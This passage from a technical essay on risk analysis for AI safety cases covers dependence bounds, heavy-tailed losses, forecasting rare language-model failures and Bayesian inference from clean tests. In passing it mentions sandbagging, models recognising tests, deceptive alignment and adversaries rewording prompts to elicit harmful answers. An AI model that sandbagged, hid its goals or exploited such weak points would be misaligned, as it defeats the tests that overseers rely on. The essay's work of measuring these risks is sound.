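These are the *Fréchet bounds*. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces the first of them to George Boole in 1854. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits exist without information about dependence. For more than two events, the probability that all of them happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and at least one minus the sum of their probabilities of not happening, or zero if that is negative.

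For the three illustrative steps, the probability that an attempt gets through all of them is between 0 and 0.1. It would be 0.1 if one target in ten had no defences and the attacker got through every step there and none anywhere else. It would be 0 if a success at the first step always alerted someone who then blocked the second. Multiplying by the range of 0 to 0.05 gives a probability between 0 and 0.005, or at most one in 200, that one attempt causes a loss above $1 billion. Assuming that the steps are independent would reduce the upper end to 0.00005. Assuming lognormal losses as well would give about 0.0000005, which is ten thousand times lower than the 0.005 that the evidence allows.

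The analyst can avoid assuming anything about dependence by asking the expert for the probability of each step given that all earlier steps succeeded. If she answers 0.1 for each of three steps, the probability that all three succeed is exactly 0.001. SaferAI asks about the steps of an attack in roughly this way. But the expert then has to imagine an attacker who has already got that far, and who is probably more skilled than average or facing a weaker target. If she instead gives each step's overall success rate, an analyst who multiplies her answers unknowingly assumes independence.

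### When the direction of the dependence is known

Analysts often know that events tend to happen together, even if they can't say how strongly. Ferson and colleagues give the example of machine parts with the same manufacturing and repair history. In that case P(A and B) is at least a × b, and the range becomes

a × b ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

If success at one illustrative step never makes the next less likely, the probability of all three succeeding is between 0.001 and 0.1. This assumption raises the lower limit to the product of the three probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who needs an upper limit on the risk. That limit stays at 0.1 because steps that always succeed together also satisfy the assumption.

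With three or more steps, showing that every pair is independent doesn't justify multiplying all the probabilities. Suppose three steps each succeed with probability 0.1, and tests show that every pair is exactly independent, so any two succeed together with probability 0.01. All three could still succeed together with any probability from 0 to 0.01, and that maximum is ten times the product, 0.001.

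### Likely claims and unlikely failures

Not knowing the dependence between steps loosens the bound on risk far more in some problems than in others. The table compares two kinds of problem that come up in safety cases, using invented numbers.

| Combination | If independent | Whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, each true with probability 0.95, are all true | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
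| Ten claims, each true with probability 0.99, are all true | 0.904 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Three safeguards, each failing with probability 0.1, all fail | 0.001 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Three safeguards, each failing with probability 0.001, all fail | 0.000000001 | 0 to 0.001 |

For the claims, the worst case is the lower limit, which is close to the probability under independence when each claim is well supported. Small chances of error nearly add up even when the claims are independent, because two claims are seldom false together. A developer whose argument needs ten claims at 0.95 can drop the independence assumption and lose about ten percentage points of confidence, or less than one if each claim is held at 0.99. The lower limit is zero, and so no longer useful, once the chances of error add up to one or more. This happens with twenty claims at 0.95, which would all be true with probability 0.36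 if they were independent.

For the safeguards, the worst case is the upper limit on the probability that they all fail, which is a hundred or a million times the figure calculated by assuming independence. This ratio grows as the safeguards get better. The probability is as small as the product only if the safeguards rarely fail together, and data on each safeguard alone can't show whether that is true.

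This is a serious problem for defence in depth, the strategy of combining several imperfect safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the extent to which seven techniques for aligning AI share seven ways of failing. According to the paper, using several techniques would add no protection if they all failed under exactly the same conditions. A developer therefore needs evidence about joint failures, for example from tests that attack all the safeguards at once, to claim that the combination is more reliable than its best safeguard.

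Unknown dependence matters much less for alternative routes to harm than for steps that must all succeed. If an attacker has three routes, each open with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one is open is 0.271 if they are independent and between 0.1 and 0.3 if their dependence is unknown. Dependence also has little effect on the bound for total losses. For two successful illustrative attacks, the highest probability of a combined loss above $1 billion rises only from 0.0975 to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 without the assumption of independence. By contrast, the probability that *both* attacks cost more than $100 million is 0.0025 if they are independent, but could be as high as 0.05 if they are not.

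### One cause behind many steps

Events usually coincide because they have a common cause. Ferson and colleagues list causes that can disable several parts of a machine at once, such as fire, flooding, vibration and shared manufacture. They cite engineering guidance that such failures often outweigh random ones.

In AI risk models the obvious common cause is general capability, which is why Jackson and colleagues doubt that parameters are independent. To see how much this matters, suppose an AI system is either "strong" or "weak", nobody knows which, and the steps are independent within each case. In every row below, each step has an overall success probability of 0.1.

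| Chance the system is strong | Step succeeds if strong | Step succeeds if weak | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00175 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.075 |

Small differences in capability barely change the result, but large ones bring it close to the Fréchet upper bound, so it isn't safe to ignore that bound.

The measurements can have a common cause as well. Testers may fail to draw out what an AI system can do (*under-elicitation*), or the system may perform below its ability on purpose (*sandbagging*). Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the related worries that systems may recognise tests and that developers may game benchmarks. Errors like these lower every estimate at once. Suppose testers measure 0.1 for each illustrative step, but there is a 10 percent chance that they missed most of the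 system's ability and the true rates are all 0.5. Even if the steps are otherwise independent, the probability of all three is

0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0134,

about 13 times the original product. The Fréchet bounds give no protection against this. They allow for any dependence between the steps, but they take the probability of each step as given, and with true rates of 0.5 the ceiling would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

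### Parent nodes and copulas

In a Bayesian network, an analyst can include a common cause explicitly by adding a *parent node*, such as "general capability", with an arrow to every step it affects. The analyst then needs the probability of each capability level and the success rate of each step at each level. The number of inputs can grow exponentially as nodes gain parents. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the new parameters may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

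She can benefit from the node without filling in all of it. Suppose the experts on the illustrative attack agree that even the strongest plausible system would succeed at any given step at most 40 percent of the time, and that the steps are linked only through capability. The first step succeeds with probability 0.1, and each later step then succeeds with probability at most 0.4, so the probability that all three succeed is at most 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. If greater capability never makes a step harder, that probability is also at least 0.001. This range is much narrower than 0 to 0.1, and a reviewer can dispute each assumption behind it separately.

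To model the dependence between quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, many analysts use a *copula*. This is a function C(u, v) that gives the probability that the first quantity is at or below its u-quantile and the second is at or below its v-quantile. It describes the dependence separately from the two quantities' individual distributions. If the quantities are independent, C(u, v) = uv. Every copula lies between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v), which are the Fréchet bounds again.

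Choosing a copula is as much a distributional assumption as choosing a lognormal curve. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and a "correlation" of 0.2. If this means the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, both events happen with probability 0.101. If it means the correlation setting of the Frank copula, a popular family, that probability is 0.0695, close to the 0.0638 for independent events.

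A single clearly defined number can completely describe the dependence between two events, but not between two quantities. Two quantities can be dependent in different ways that share the same correlation, and the differences are greatest in the tail. For example, the Clayton copula makes low values tend to occur together, and its mirror image does the same for high values. When both have the same rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of 0.5), the probability that two quantities both exceed their 99th percentiles is 0.0003 under the Clayton copula and 0.0071 under its mirror image, a factor of 24. An expert who says that attackers and damage are "moderately correlated" hasn't said which copula applies, and records of ordinary years contain few cases that could distinguish them.

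### How Bates got from 18.7 to 1.6 percent

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Alex Bates wrote for a 2022 contest held by the grant-maker Future Fund, has a headline estimate of about 1.6 percent for the risk that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), once invented, gets out of control and causes a catastrophe. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps based on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with each step conditional on the ones before. The pooled answers ranged from 57.0 percent, for an AI system's power growing until it disempowers humanity, to 97.2 percent, for strong incentives to build such systems. The product of the six pooled answers is 18.7 percent. When Bates asked about the whole chain directly, the pooled answer was 23.2 percent.

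The lower figure comes from a simulation. In each of 5,000 passes, Bates picked a respondent at random separately for each step and multiplied the six answers, then summarised the 5,000 products by their geometric mean of odds. Drawing each step from a different person treats opinions about the steps as independent, and the geometric mean gives heavy weight to the lowest products. In reply to questions, Bates also calculated the results without mixing respondents, so the effects of these two choices can be separated.

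| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowers the result by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, while changing the average lowers it by a factor of 6 to 7.5. Most of the "dissolving" therefore comes from the choice of average, and fairly little from independence. The 18.7 percent figure also uses geometric means of odds, but Bates took them for each step before multiplying. Taking them after multiplying gives 2.3 percent from the same answers.

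Critics attacked both choices. One who objected to assuming independence imagined two people, the first giving each of six steps 10 percent and the second giving each 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the average to 2.6 percent, because it treats a general disagreement about AI as six unrelated disagreements. Bates had acknowledged that the method was very sensitive to correlation, but replied that the correlations in the survey were mostly modest and might be halving the result, which didn't matter much when opinions differed by orders of magnitude. The table supports that reply for this survey, but the reply wouldn't hold for a panel divided like the imaginary pair.

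The objection to the summary is harder to answer. The simulation gives a 7.6 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk exceeds 35 percent. As one critic pointed out, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, which is more than the headline figure. If the products are risks in possible worlds, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean. Bates accepted this for an example with coins, but kept a weak preference for the geometric mean when pooling forecasts and said that the distribution mattered more than either average. The geometric mean can reasonably be defended as a way to pool people's opinions, but the essay also concludes that "we probably live in a low-risk world", which treats the products as risks in possible worlds and is inconsistent with that defense. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose from 1.6 to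 about 7 percent when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

Other critics objected that a model in which six things must all go wrong leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and that people asked for conditional probabilities often don't fully take the earlier steps as given. Bates agreed that the structure of the model needed its own analysis, but had found no other quantitative model to compare it with.

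### A narrow interval from 23 independent draws

Bates's independent draws lowered an average. Independent draws can also narrow a range, as a preprint from June 2026 shows. It estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. That interval is very narrow for a question on which experts differ by factors of ten or more.

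The model has six threats, such as deceptive alignment (an AI system that only appears to share its developers' goals) and the misuse of AI as a weapon. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it:

P(loss of control) = sum over threats of (starting probability × probability that every barrier fails).

This makes 23 uncertain inputs, each with a triangular distribution defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. The ranges aren't especially narrow. The starting probability of deceptive alignment ranges from 15 to 30 percent, and every barrier's failure probability can vary by ten percentage points either way. According to the notes on the inputs, the cited source often gives no such figure and the range is an inference.

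The interval is narrow because each of the 1,000 passes draws all 23 inputs independently, so high draws for some inputs usually offset low draws for others. Each threat's contribution has a standard deviation of roughly 20 percent of its mean, but for the sum of the six contributions the figure is only about 9 percent. Recalculating from the published inputs shows how the interval depends on the assumption of independence.

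| How the inputs vary | 90 percent interval for loss of control |
|---|---|
| As the preprint reports | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All 23 independently, recalculated | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| Same, but a barrier listed under several threats has one value | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| All high or low together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

Independent sampling is enough to explain the whole effect. The last row is an extreme case, but the truth could well lie partway towards it, because the same few publications supply many of the inputs, and anyone who underestimates one threat from AI may underestimate the rest. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving just the six starting probabilities together from their lowest to their highest values raises the result from 8.2 to 17.9 percent. The preprint nevertheless describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. Running more passes would only locate the ends of the same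 interval more exactly.

The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently, because it multiplies their failure probabilities, and this assumption affects the estimate itself. For runaway self-improvement, the barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45, and the product is 0.108. If a system able to defeat one barrier can usually defeat the others, the probability that all three fail could be as high as 0.4, which is the Fréchet ceiling. Applying this ceiling to all six threats, with every input at its most likely value, raises the upper limit on the probability of loss of control from about 12 percent to 38 percent. With every input at its highest value, the limit is 67 percent. The preprint mentions that correlated failures could make the risk higher than estimated, but its interval does not account for them.

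## The tail beyond the last elicited quantile

The evidence for the illustrative attack doesn't show how its steps depend on each other. It also doesn't show how the top 5 percent of losses are distributed, so the probability of a loss above $1 billion, given success, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. An analyst who wants a single number has to choose a curve for the top 5 percent.

### Four curves through the same percentiles

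All four curves in the table match the three illustrative percentiles exactly. The first is a triangle on a logarithmic scale, which ends at $290 million. The second is the lognormal. The other two follow the lognormal up to $100 million and then switch to a *Pareto tail*, in which, with x in millions of dollars,

P(loss > x) = 0.05 × (100 / x)^α.

| Curve | Loss above $1 billion | Loss above $10 billion | Mean loss |
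|---|---|---|---|
| Log-scale triangle | 0 | 0 | $23.8 million |
| Lognormal | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 | $26.6 million |
| Pareto tail, α = 2 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | $25.9 million |
| Pareto tail, α = 1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | infinite |

An analyst can't use the elicited numbers to choose between the rows, because every row reproduces them. Loss records would help, but it would take many of them. Suppose the analyst had records of 200 successful attacks, none of which cost more than $1 billion. That outcome has probability 0.90 under the lognormal and 0.37 under the Pareto tail with α = 1, so it favours the lognormal by a factor of only 2.5.

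The curves differ in how fast the exceedance probability falls. In a *thin* tail, such as that of the normal distribution, it falls at least as fast as an exponential curve. In a *heavy* tail, it falls more slowly than any exponential. A *power-law* tail is a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding a large loss x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where α is the *tail exponent*. Exceeding a loss ten times as large is about a tenth as likely if α = 1 and a hundredth as likely if α = 2. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2.

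The lognormal has a heavy tail, but it is not a power law because it keeps getting steeper on a log-log plot. The illustrative lognormal falls like a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 at $100 million and about 2.5 at $1 billion. Because the exponent changes gradually, the two are easy to confuse over a limited range of losses.

The mean monetary loss can't be infinite, because the amount that can be lost is finite. The usual remedy is to cap losses, so the next table counts any loss above the cap as equal to the cap. It also adds an exponent of 0.6, which is close to an estimate for pandemics discussed below.

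| Tail above $100 million | Mean with a $1 billion cap | Mean with a $1 trillion cap | Mean with a $100 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $26.4 million | $26.6 million | $26.6 million |
| Pareto, α = 1 | $32 million | $67 million | $90 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.6 | $40 million | $506 million | $3.1 billion |

Under the lognormal, the cap hardly affects the mean. With a power-law tail and an exponent of 0.6, raising the cap from $1 billion to $100 trillion (somewhat less than a year of world output) multiplies the mean by almost 80, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of cap.

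### What extreme value theory can supply

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It rests on two theorems.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. As n grows, the analyst shifts and rescales the maximum to keep it from drifting off. If its distribution then converges, the limit is one of three types. The Fréchet type arises from power-law tails, the Weibull type from certain distributions with a finite upper bound, and the Gumbel type from most thin tails and from the lognormal.

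The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all the values above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount Y by which they exceed u approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(Y > y) ≈ (1 + ξy / β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail follows a power law with exponent 1/ξ if ξ is positive, declines exponentially if ξ is zero, and ends at a maximum value if ξ is negative.

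The theorems give a reason to choose one family of curves over others, but they don't determine ξ or how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good. A lognormal approaches the limit very slowly, so a sample from one can look like it came from a power law. In their basic form, both theorems also assume independent observations from an unchanging distribution. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI alignment lacks such stationary dynamics, as well as base rates and well-defined failure modes.

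Even when all the assumptions hold, a few extreme losses give only an imprecise estimate of the exponent. Bruce Hill's standard estimate takes the k values above the threshold and divides k by the sum of ln(value / threshold). Its standard error is about α / √k. Suppose ten illustrative losses exceed $100 million, which would take about 200 successful attacks, and the estimate is 1. The 95 percent interval for the exponent then runs from 0.48 to 1.71, and the probability of a loss above $1 billion, given success, could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.017. Estimating the exponent to within 0.1 would take about 380 losses above $100 million, or about 7,700 successful attacks.

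### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Martin Weitzman, 2009) shows how a heavy tail can affect a cost-benefit analysis. Its *dismal theorem* starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor. If future consumption is C, with today's level set to 1, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90 percent of its consumption as it is to today's society.

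If we write C as e^(−Z), a large Z is a disaster, and the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is the average of e^(ηZ). This average is finite if Z has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. But nobody knows the standard deviation, and an analyst who estimates it from limited data, starting from a prior that doesn't rule out very large values, gets a power-law tail for Z. The probability of a disaster then falls as a power of Z while its weight grows exponentially, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost anything to have slightly more in the worst futures. Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, and acknowledged that the answer depends heavily on that level.

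William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, such as from an asteroid, and they don't. In his climate model, catastrophe required very high sensitivity to greenhouse gases, steeply rising damage and a lack of policy response together.

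Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but a finite answer can still depend almost entirely on a floor on consumption for which nobody has evidence. With η = 2, a one-in-10,000 chance that consumption falls to 1 percent of today's level contributes 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 to the average, as much as the nearly certain case in which nothing happens. If consumption falls to 0.1 percent instead, the contribution is 100.

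### Exponents from pandemics and wars

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimated a tail exponent for real catastrophes. It collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years, each with at least 1,000 deaths, and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the roughly 25 with more than 200,000. The estimated shape parameter ξ was about 1.6, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.6. With an exponent this low, the mean death toll would be infinite if there were no upper limit on deaths.

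Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so Cirillo and Taleb first converted death tolls to a scale with no upper limit. The conversion leaves small tolls almost unchanged and maps a toll equal to the whole population to infinity. They fitted the power law to the transformed tolls and converted the result back, which gives a finite mean that depends on the population. *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), their earlier paper on war deaths, used the same method and also found an exponent below 1.

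The standard error of the pandemic ξ was about 0.5, so a rough 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values at which the mean is finite even without a limit. Álvaro Corral reanalysed the data in *Tail of the Distribution of Fatalities in Epidemics* (2021) and found the case for a power law inconclusive. Samples he simulated from a lognormal distribution looked just like the historical record.

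The record is also open to objection because ancient death tolls are partly guesswork. Cirillo and Taleb altered the tolls at random and left out some events, and the tail stayed heavy. This suggests that the result is robust to random errors, but the test can't correct for changes in medicine, travel and population over 25 centuries. The data give good reason not to assume a thin tail for pandemics, but they don't provide an exponent that an analyst could apply to cyberattacks or to loss of control over AI.

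### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models are easier to study in one respect, because testers can generate as many observations as they can pay for. Several teams have therefore extrapolated into a tail and then checked the estimate against a much larger sample.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would rank a particular word fragment first when given random inputs. They used eight kinds of input and very small models with one, two or four layers. The true frequencies, which took about four billion samples to establish, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

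The best methods used *importance sampling*. They sampled from inputs that make the rare output more likely, then reduced each result's weight in proportion to how much more likely they had made it. Fitting a normal curve to the model's internal scores and estimating the probability from its tail did barely better than guessing one constant. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the ranking of methods depends on the penalty for errors. A method that tends to overestimate can rank higher when underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they are in a safety case. Importance sampling sometimes finds no failing input and returns an estimate of zero.

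In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory to commercial models. They studied a query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps.

1. Measure p for a few hundred test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score.
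4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

A Gumbel-type tail implies the straight line. Jones and colleagues chose that type partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, and they suggest testing the other types in future.

In the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The typical error (a geometric average) was a factor of about 105 with 100 sampled queries and about 22 with 1,000. This tail method uses only the ten highest scores in each sample, so for comparison they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Across all sample sizes, the typical error was a factor of 47 for the tail method and 235 for the bell curve. The tail method's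 forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, and the bell curve's 72 percent. When the task was to forecast how often queries would cross a dangerous threshold, the typical errors were factors of 6 and 4,500, so a curve that fits most of the data can be thousands of times too low in the tail.

The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, whereas a popular model handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they didn't test it that far, and their forecasts have no uncertainty ranges. A slope fitted to ten points is imprecise for the same reason that an exponent estimated from ten losses is.

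Later work has greatly reduced the number of samples needed to measure the individual probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards unsafe answers by altering their internal activations, then reweighted the results. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also forecast the worst case on unseen queries well, but the extrapolation was short. They split 7,725 reworded questions at random into 30 percent for testing and 70 percent for checking, so versions of the same questions almost certainly appeared in both parts.

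Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolated over a different variable, how far safety training has shifted a model's word probabilities. They reversed that shift step by step until failures became common, measured the failure rate there, and followed its trend back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to about one in 100,000. The trend is straight over only part of the range, so the method has to find that part first. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on inputs where models tend to fail, and reports standard errors of about 1 percent of the estimate for error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

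In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with the rates observed after release. They made the forecasts by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new one write the next reply. Forecasts for each kind of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the observed rate was 35.2, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the working environment faithfully. Because the method counts cases and doesn't extrapolate, it can't estimate rates below about one in 33,000.

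### Adversaries and changes in use

All these estimates depend on which queries the testers draw. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues more generally that an assessment of reliability has to specify the intended use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading these estimates as rates in deployment.

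A change in how a model is used can greatly increase its failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million ordinary queries, but once in 100 queries of an unusual kind that makes up a millionth of the traffic. The overall failure rate is two in 100 million. If a new product raises the unusual kind to a thousandth of the traffic, the rate becomes about one in 100,000, which is 500 times higher, although the model hasn't changed. A tail fitted to the old traffic can't predict this increase.

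An analyst can bound how much a change in the mix of queries raises the failure rate without knowing which queries are dangerous. If no kind of query becomes more than K times as common as it was in testing, and the model fails on each kind as often as before, the failure rate can't rise more than K-fold. For ordinary drift between releases, K may be small. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with a perfectly faithful environment, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

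No such K exists for an adversary, who looks for the failing query and then sends it repeatedly. The relevant quantity is the worst query the adversary can find, rather than a quantile of normal traffic. Finding a failing query may not be hard. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. The most effective wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and left changes in the mix of queries to future work. The same difficulty affects the illustrative losses, because attackers who learn which targets are most damaging will change the distribution that past losses came from.

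### What can justify a cap or a limit on the tail

Some caps follow from the nature of the quantity. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, and in the power network that Tindemans and Strbac simulated, a failure can't cut off more than the total demand. Such caps are safe to assume, but they are often too high to give a useful bound, as the $100 trillion column shows. The cap also has to apply to the harm in question. For example, a company's assets limit the compensation it can pay, but it can cause damage that exceeds them.

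A historical record can bound estimates of how often something happens, provided the conditions that produced the record persist. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their risk. If years are independent and the yearly probability is constant, 50 years without an event put that probability below about 0.06 with 95 percent confidence. This does not bound how large an attack would be. An analyst who expects AI to make such attacks easier can use the bound to estimate the baseline risk, but not the future risk. Humanity's long survival is likewise good evidence that natural extinction risks are low, but almost no evidence about the risk from a technology that is a few years old.

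An analyst can also limit the tail without assuming a maximum loss. If she can defend the claim that, above $100 million, the exceedance probability falls at least as fast as a power law with exponent 1, then the probability of a loss above $1 billion, given success, is at most 0.005. That is a tenth of the upper limit from the percentiles alone. Support for the claim would have to come from data on many comparable losses or from knowledge of how the damage arises, for example if it grows with the number of computers running one program and that number is known.

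Several common arguments support neither a cap nor a tail limit. The largest loss so far isn't a maximum, and neither is the point where a fitted curve ends. A good fit below $100 million justifies neither a cap nor a tail limit, since the lognormal and both Pareto curves are identical there. Extreme value theory alone doesn't limit the tail, because it permits every exponent. If an expert can't think of a way to lose more than $1 billion, the analyst should record that as the expert's judgement and ask how sure she is.

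## Robust Bayesian analysis and conservative inference from tests

Developers have test results as well as expert opinion, and for a serious failure the result is often a long run of tests in which it never happened. Bayes's rule combines the two:

probability of a failure rate after the tests ∝ probability before the tests × probability of the test results at that rate.

The distribution before the tests is the *prior*, the distribution after them is the *posterior*, and the probability of the test results at a given failure rate is the *likelihood*. If each test fails independently with probability x, the likelihood of n tests without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the likelihood is 0.00004 at a failure rate of one in 100, 0.37 at one in 1,000, 0.999 at one in a million and 0.999999 at one in a billion. The tests nearly rule out a rate of one in 100. But they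 barely change the relative probabilities an analyst assigns to one in a million and one in a billion, because the likelihoods at those two rates are almost equal.

When no test fails, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is 0.001 under a Beta(1, 1) prior and 0.0005 under Beta(0.5, 0.5). It is 0.00001 under Beta(0.01, 1), which puts most of its probability close to zero. If 50 of the 1,000 tests had failed, all three priors would give about 0.05.

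Robust Bayesian analysis repeats the calculation for every prior in a class, called a credal set, and reports the range of answers. The range depends on which priors the analyst includes.

### Three classes of priors

The *contamination class* suits an analyst who has a base prior but doesn't fully trust it. She keeps a share 1 − w of the base prior and lets the remaining share w be any distribution at all. Let A be the event that the failure rate exceeds some limit. Let m be the overall probability of the test results under the base prior, and P the posterior probability of A under it. If the free share sits entirely on one rate inside A, at which the test results have likelihood L, the posterior probability of A is

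[(1 − w) × m × P + w × L] / [(1 − w) × m + w × L].

Moving any of the free share outside A would reduce the numerator of this fraction and could add only to the denominator, so it would lower the result. Inside A, a larger L adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which raises the fraction because it is below one. The upper posterior probability therefore uses the largest likelihood that any rate in A gives to the test results.

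The *quantile class* contains every prior that puts stated probabilities in stated intervals, for example 90 percent on rates of at most 0.001. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that for any prior in this class, some prior that concentrates each interval's probability at a single point gives the same answer, so a search needs to cover only these simpler priors. A third class adds the requirement that the prior have one mode, which rules out separate lumps of probability.

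The table compares the classes for a hypothetical safeguard that has passed 1,000 tests. The base prior is Beta(1, 2301), which puts 90 percent of its probability on failure rates of at most 0.001.

| Priors allowed | Highest posterior probability of a failure rate above 0.005 |
|---|---|
| The base prior only | 0.00000007 |
| The base prior with 10 percent contamination | 0.0011 |
| Any prior with 90 percent at or below 0.001 | 0.0020 |
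| The same, with one mode | 0.0003 |

Someone who used the base prior alone would report a probability about 30,000 times lower than her 90 percent judgement supports. That difference comes from the Beta curve's thin tail, for which she has no evidence.

The contamination class requires the analyst to choose a contamination level, but nobody has evidence that the right level is 10 percent rather than 5. Requiring the distribution to have one mode lowers the answer by a factor of seven, but this is hard to defend when the analyst believes that a safeguard either works almost perfectly or has a hidden flaw, because that belief has two modes. The quantile class requires the least justification, since the analyst has to defend only the probabilities she states.

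### Why complete ignorance learns nothing

If the analysis allows all priors, which would seem the most cautious choice, clean tests never narrow the range of answers, because some of those priors are already certain of one failure rate. The same happens with any credal set that allows every starting probability.

Walley's *imprecise beta model* avoids this by limiting how strongly the prior can resist the data. It uses Beta priors described by two numbers: the prior mean t, and a strength s, which works like a number of imaginary tests. After k failures in n tests, the expected failure rate is

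(k + s × t) / (n + s).

The analyst fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. With s = 2 and no tests, the probability that the next test fails can be anything from 0 to 1. After 998 tests without a failure, it lies between 0 and 0.002 (2/1,000). The width of the range after n tests is always s / (n + s), so it shrinks as tests accumulate.

The upper limit, however, depends on the choice of s. Setting s = 1 would roughly halve it, and no test result shows which value is right. A fixed, small s also assumes that prior opinion is worth no more than a couple of tests, so the method cannot represent the views of an analyst with firm reasons for suspicion.

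*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) lets both the prior mean and the prior strength vary within limits when analysing autonomous underwater robots. Usefully, surprising data can then widen the range for the failure rate. Suppose the prior mean lies between 0.01 and 0.05 and the strength between 10 and 100. If 6 of 200 tests fail, the range narrows to 0.023–0.037. If 40 of 200 fail, far more than expected, it becomes 0.137–0.193, which is wider than before testing.

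The team uses this method only for ordinary failures, which are common enough to count. After a catastrophic failure, engineers would normally redesign the robot, which makes the old data obsolete. The current data therefore never include a catastrophic failure, so for these failures the team uses a method designed for data in which no failures have occurred.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

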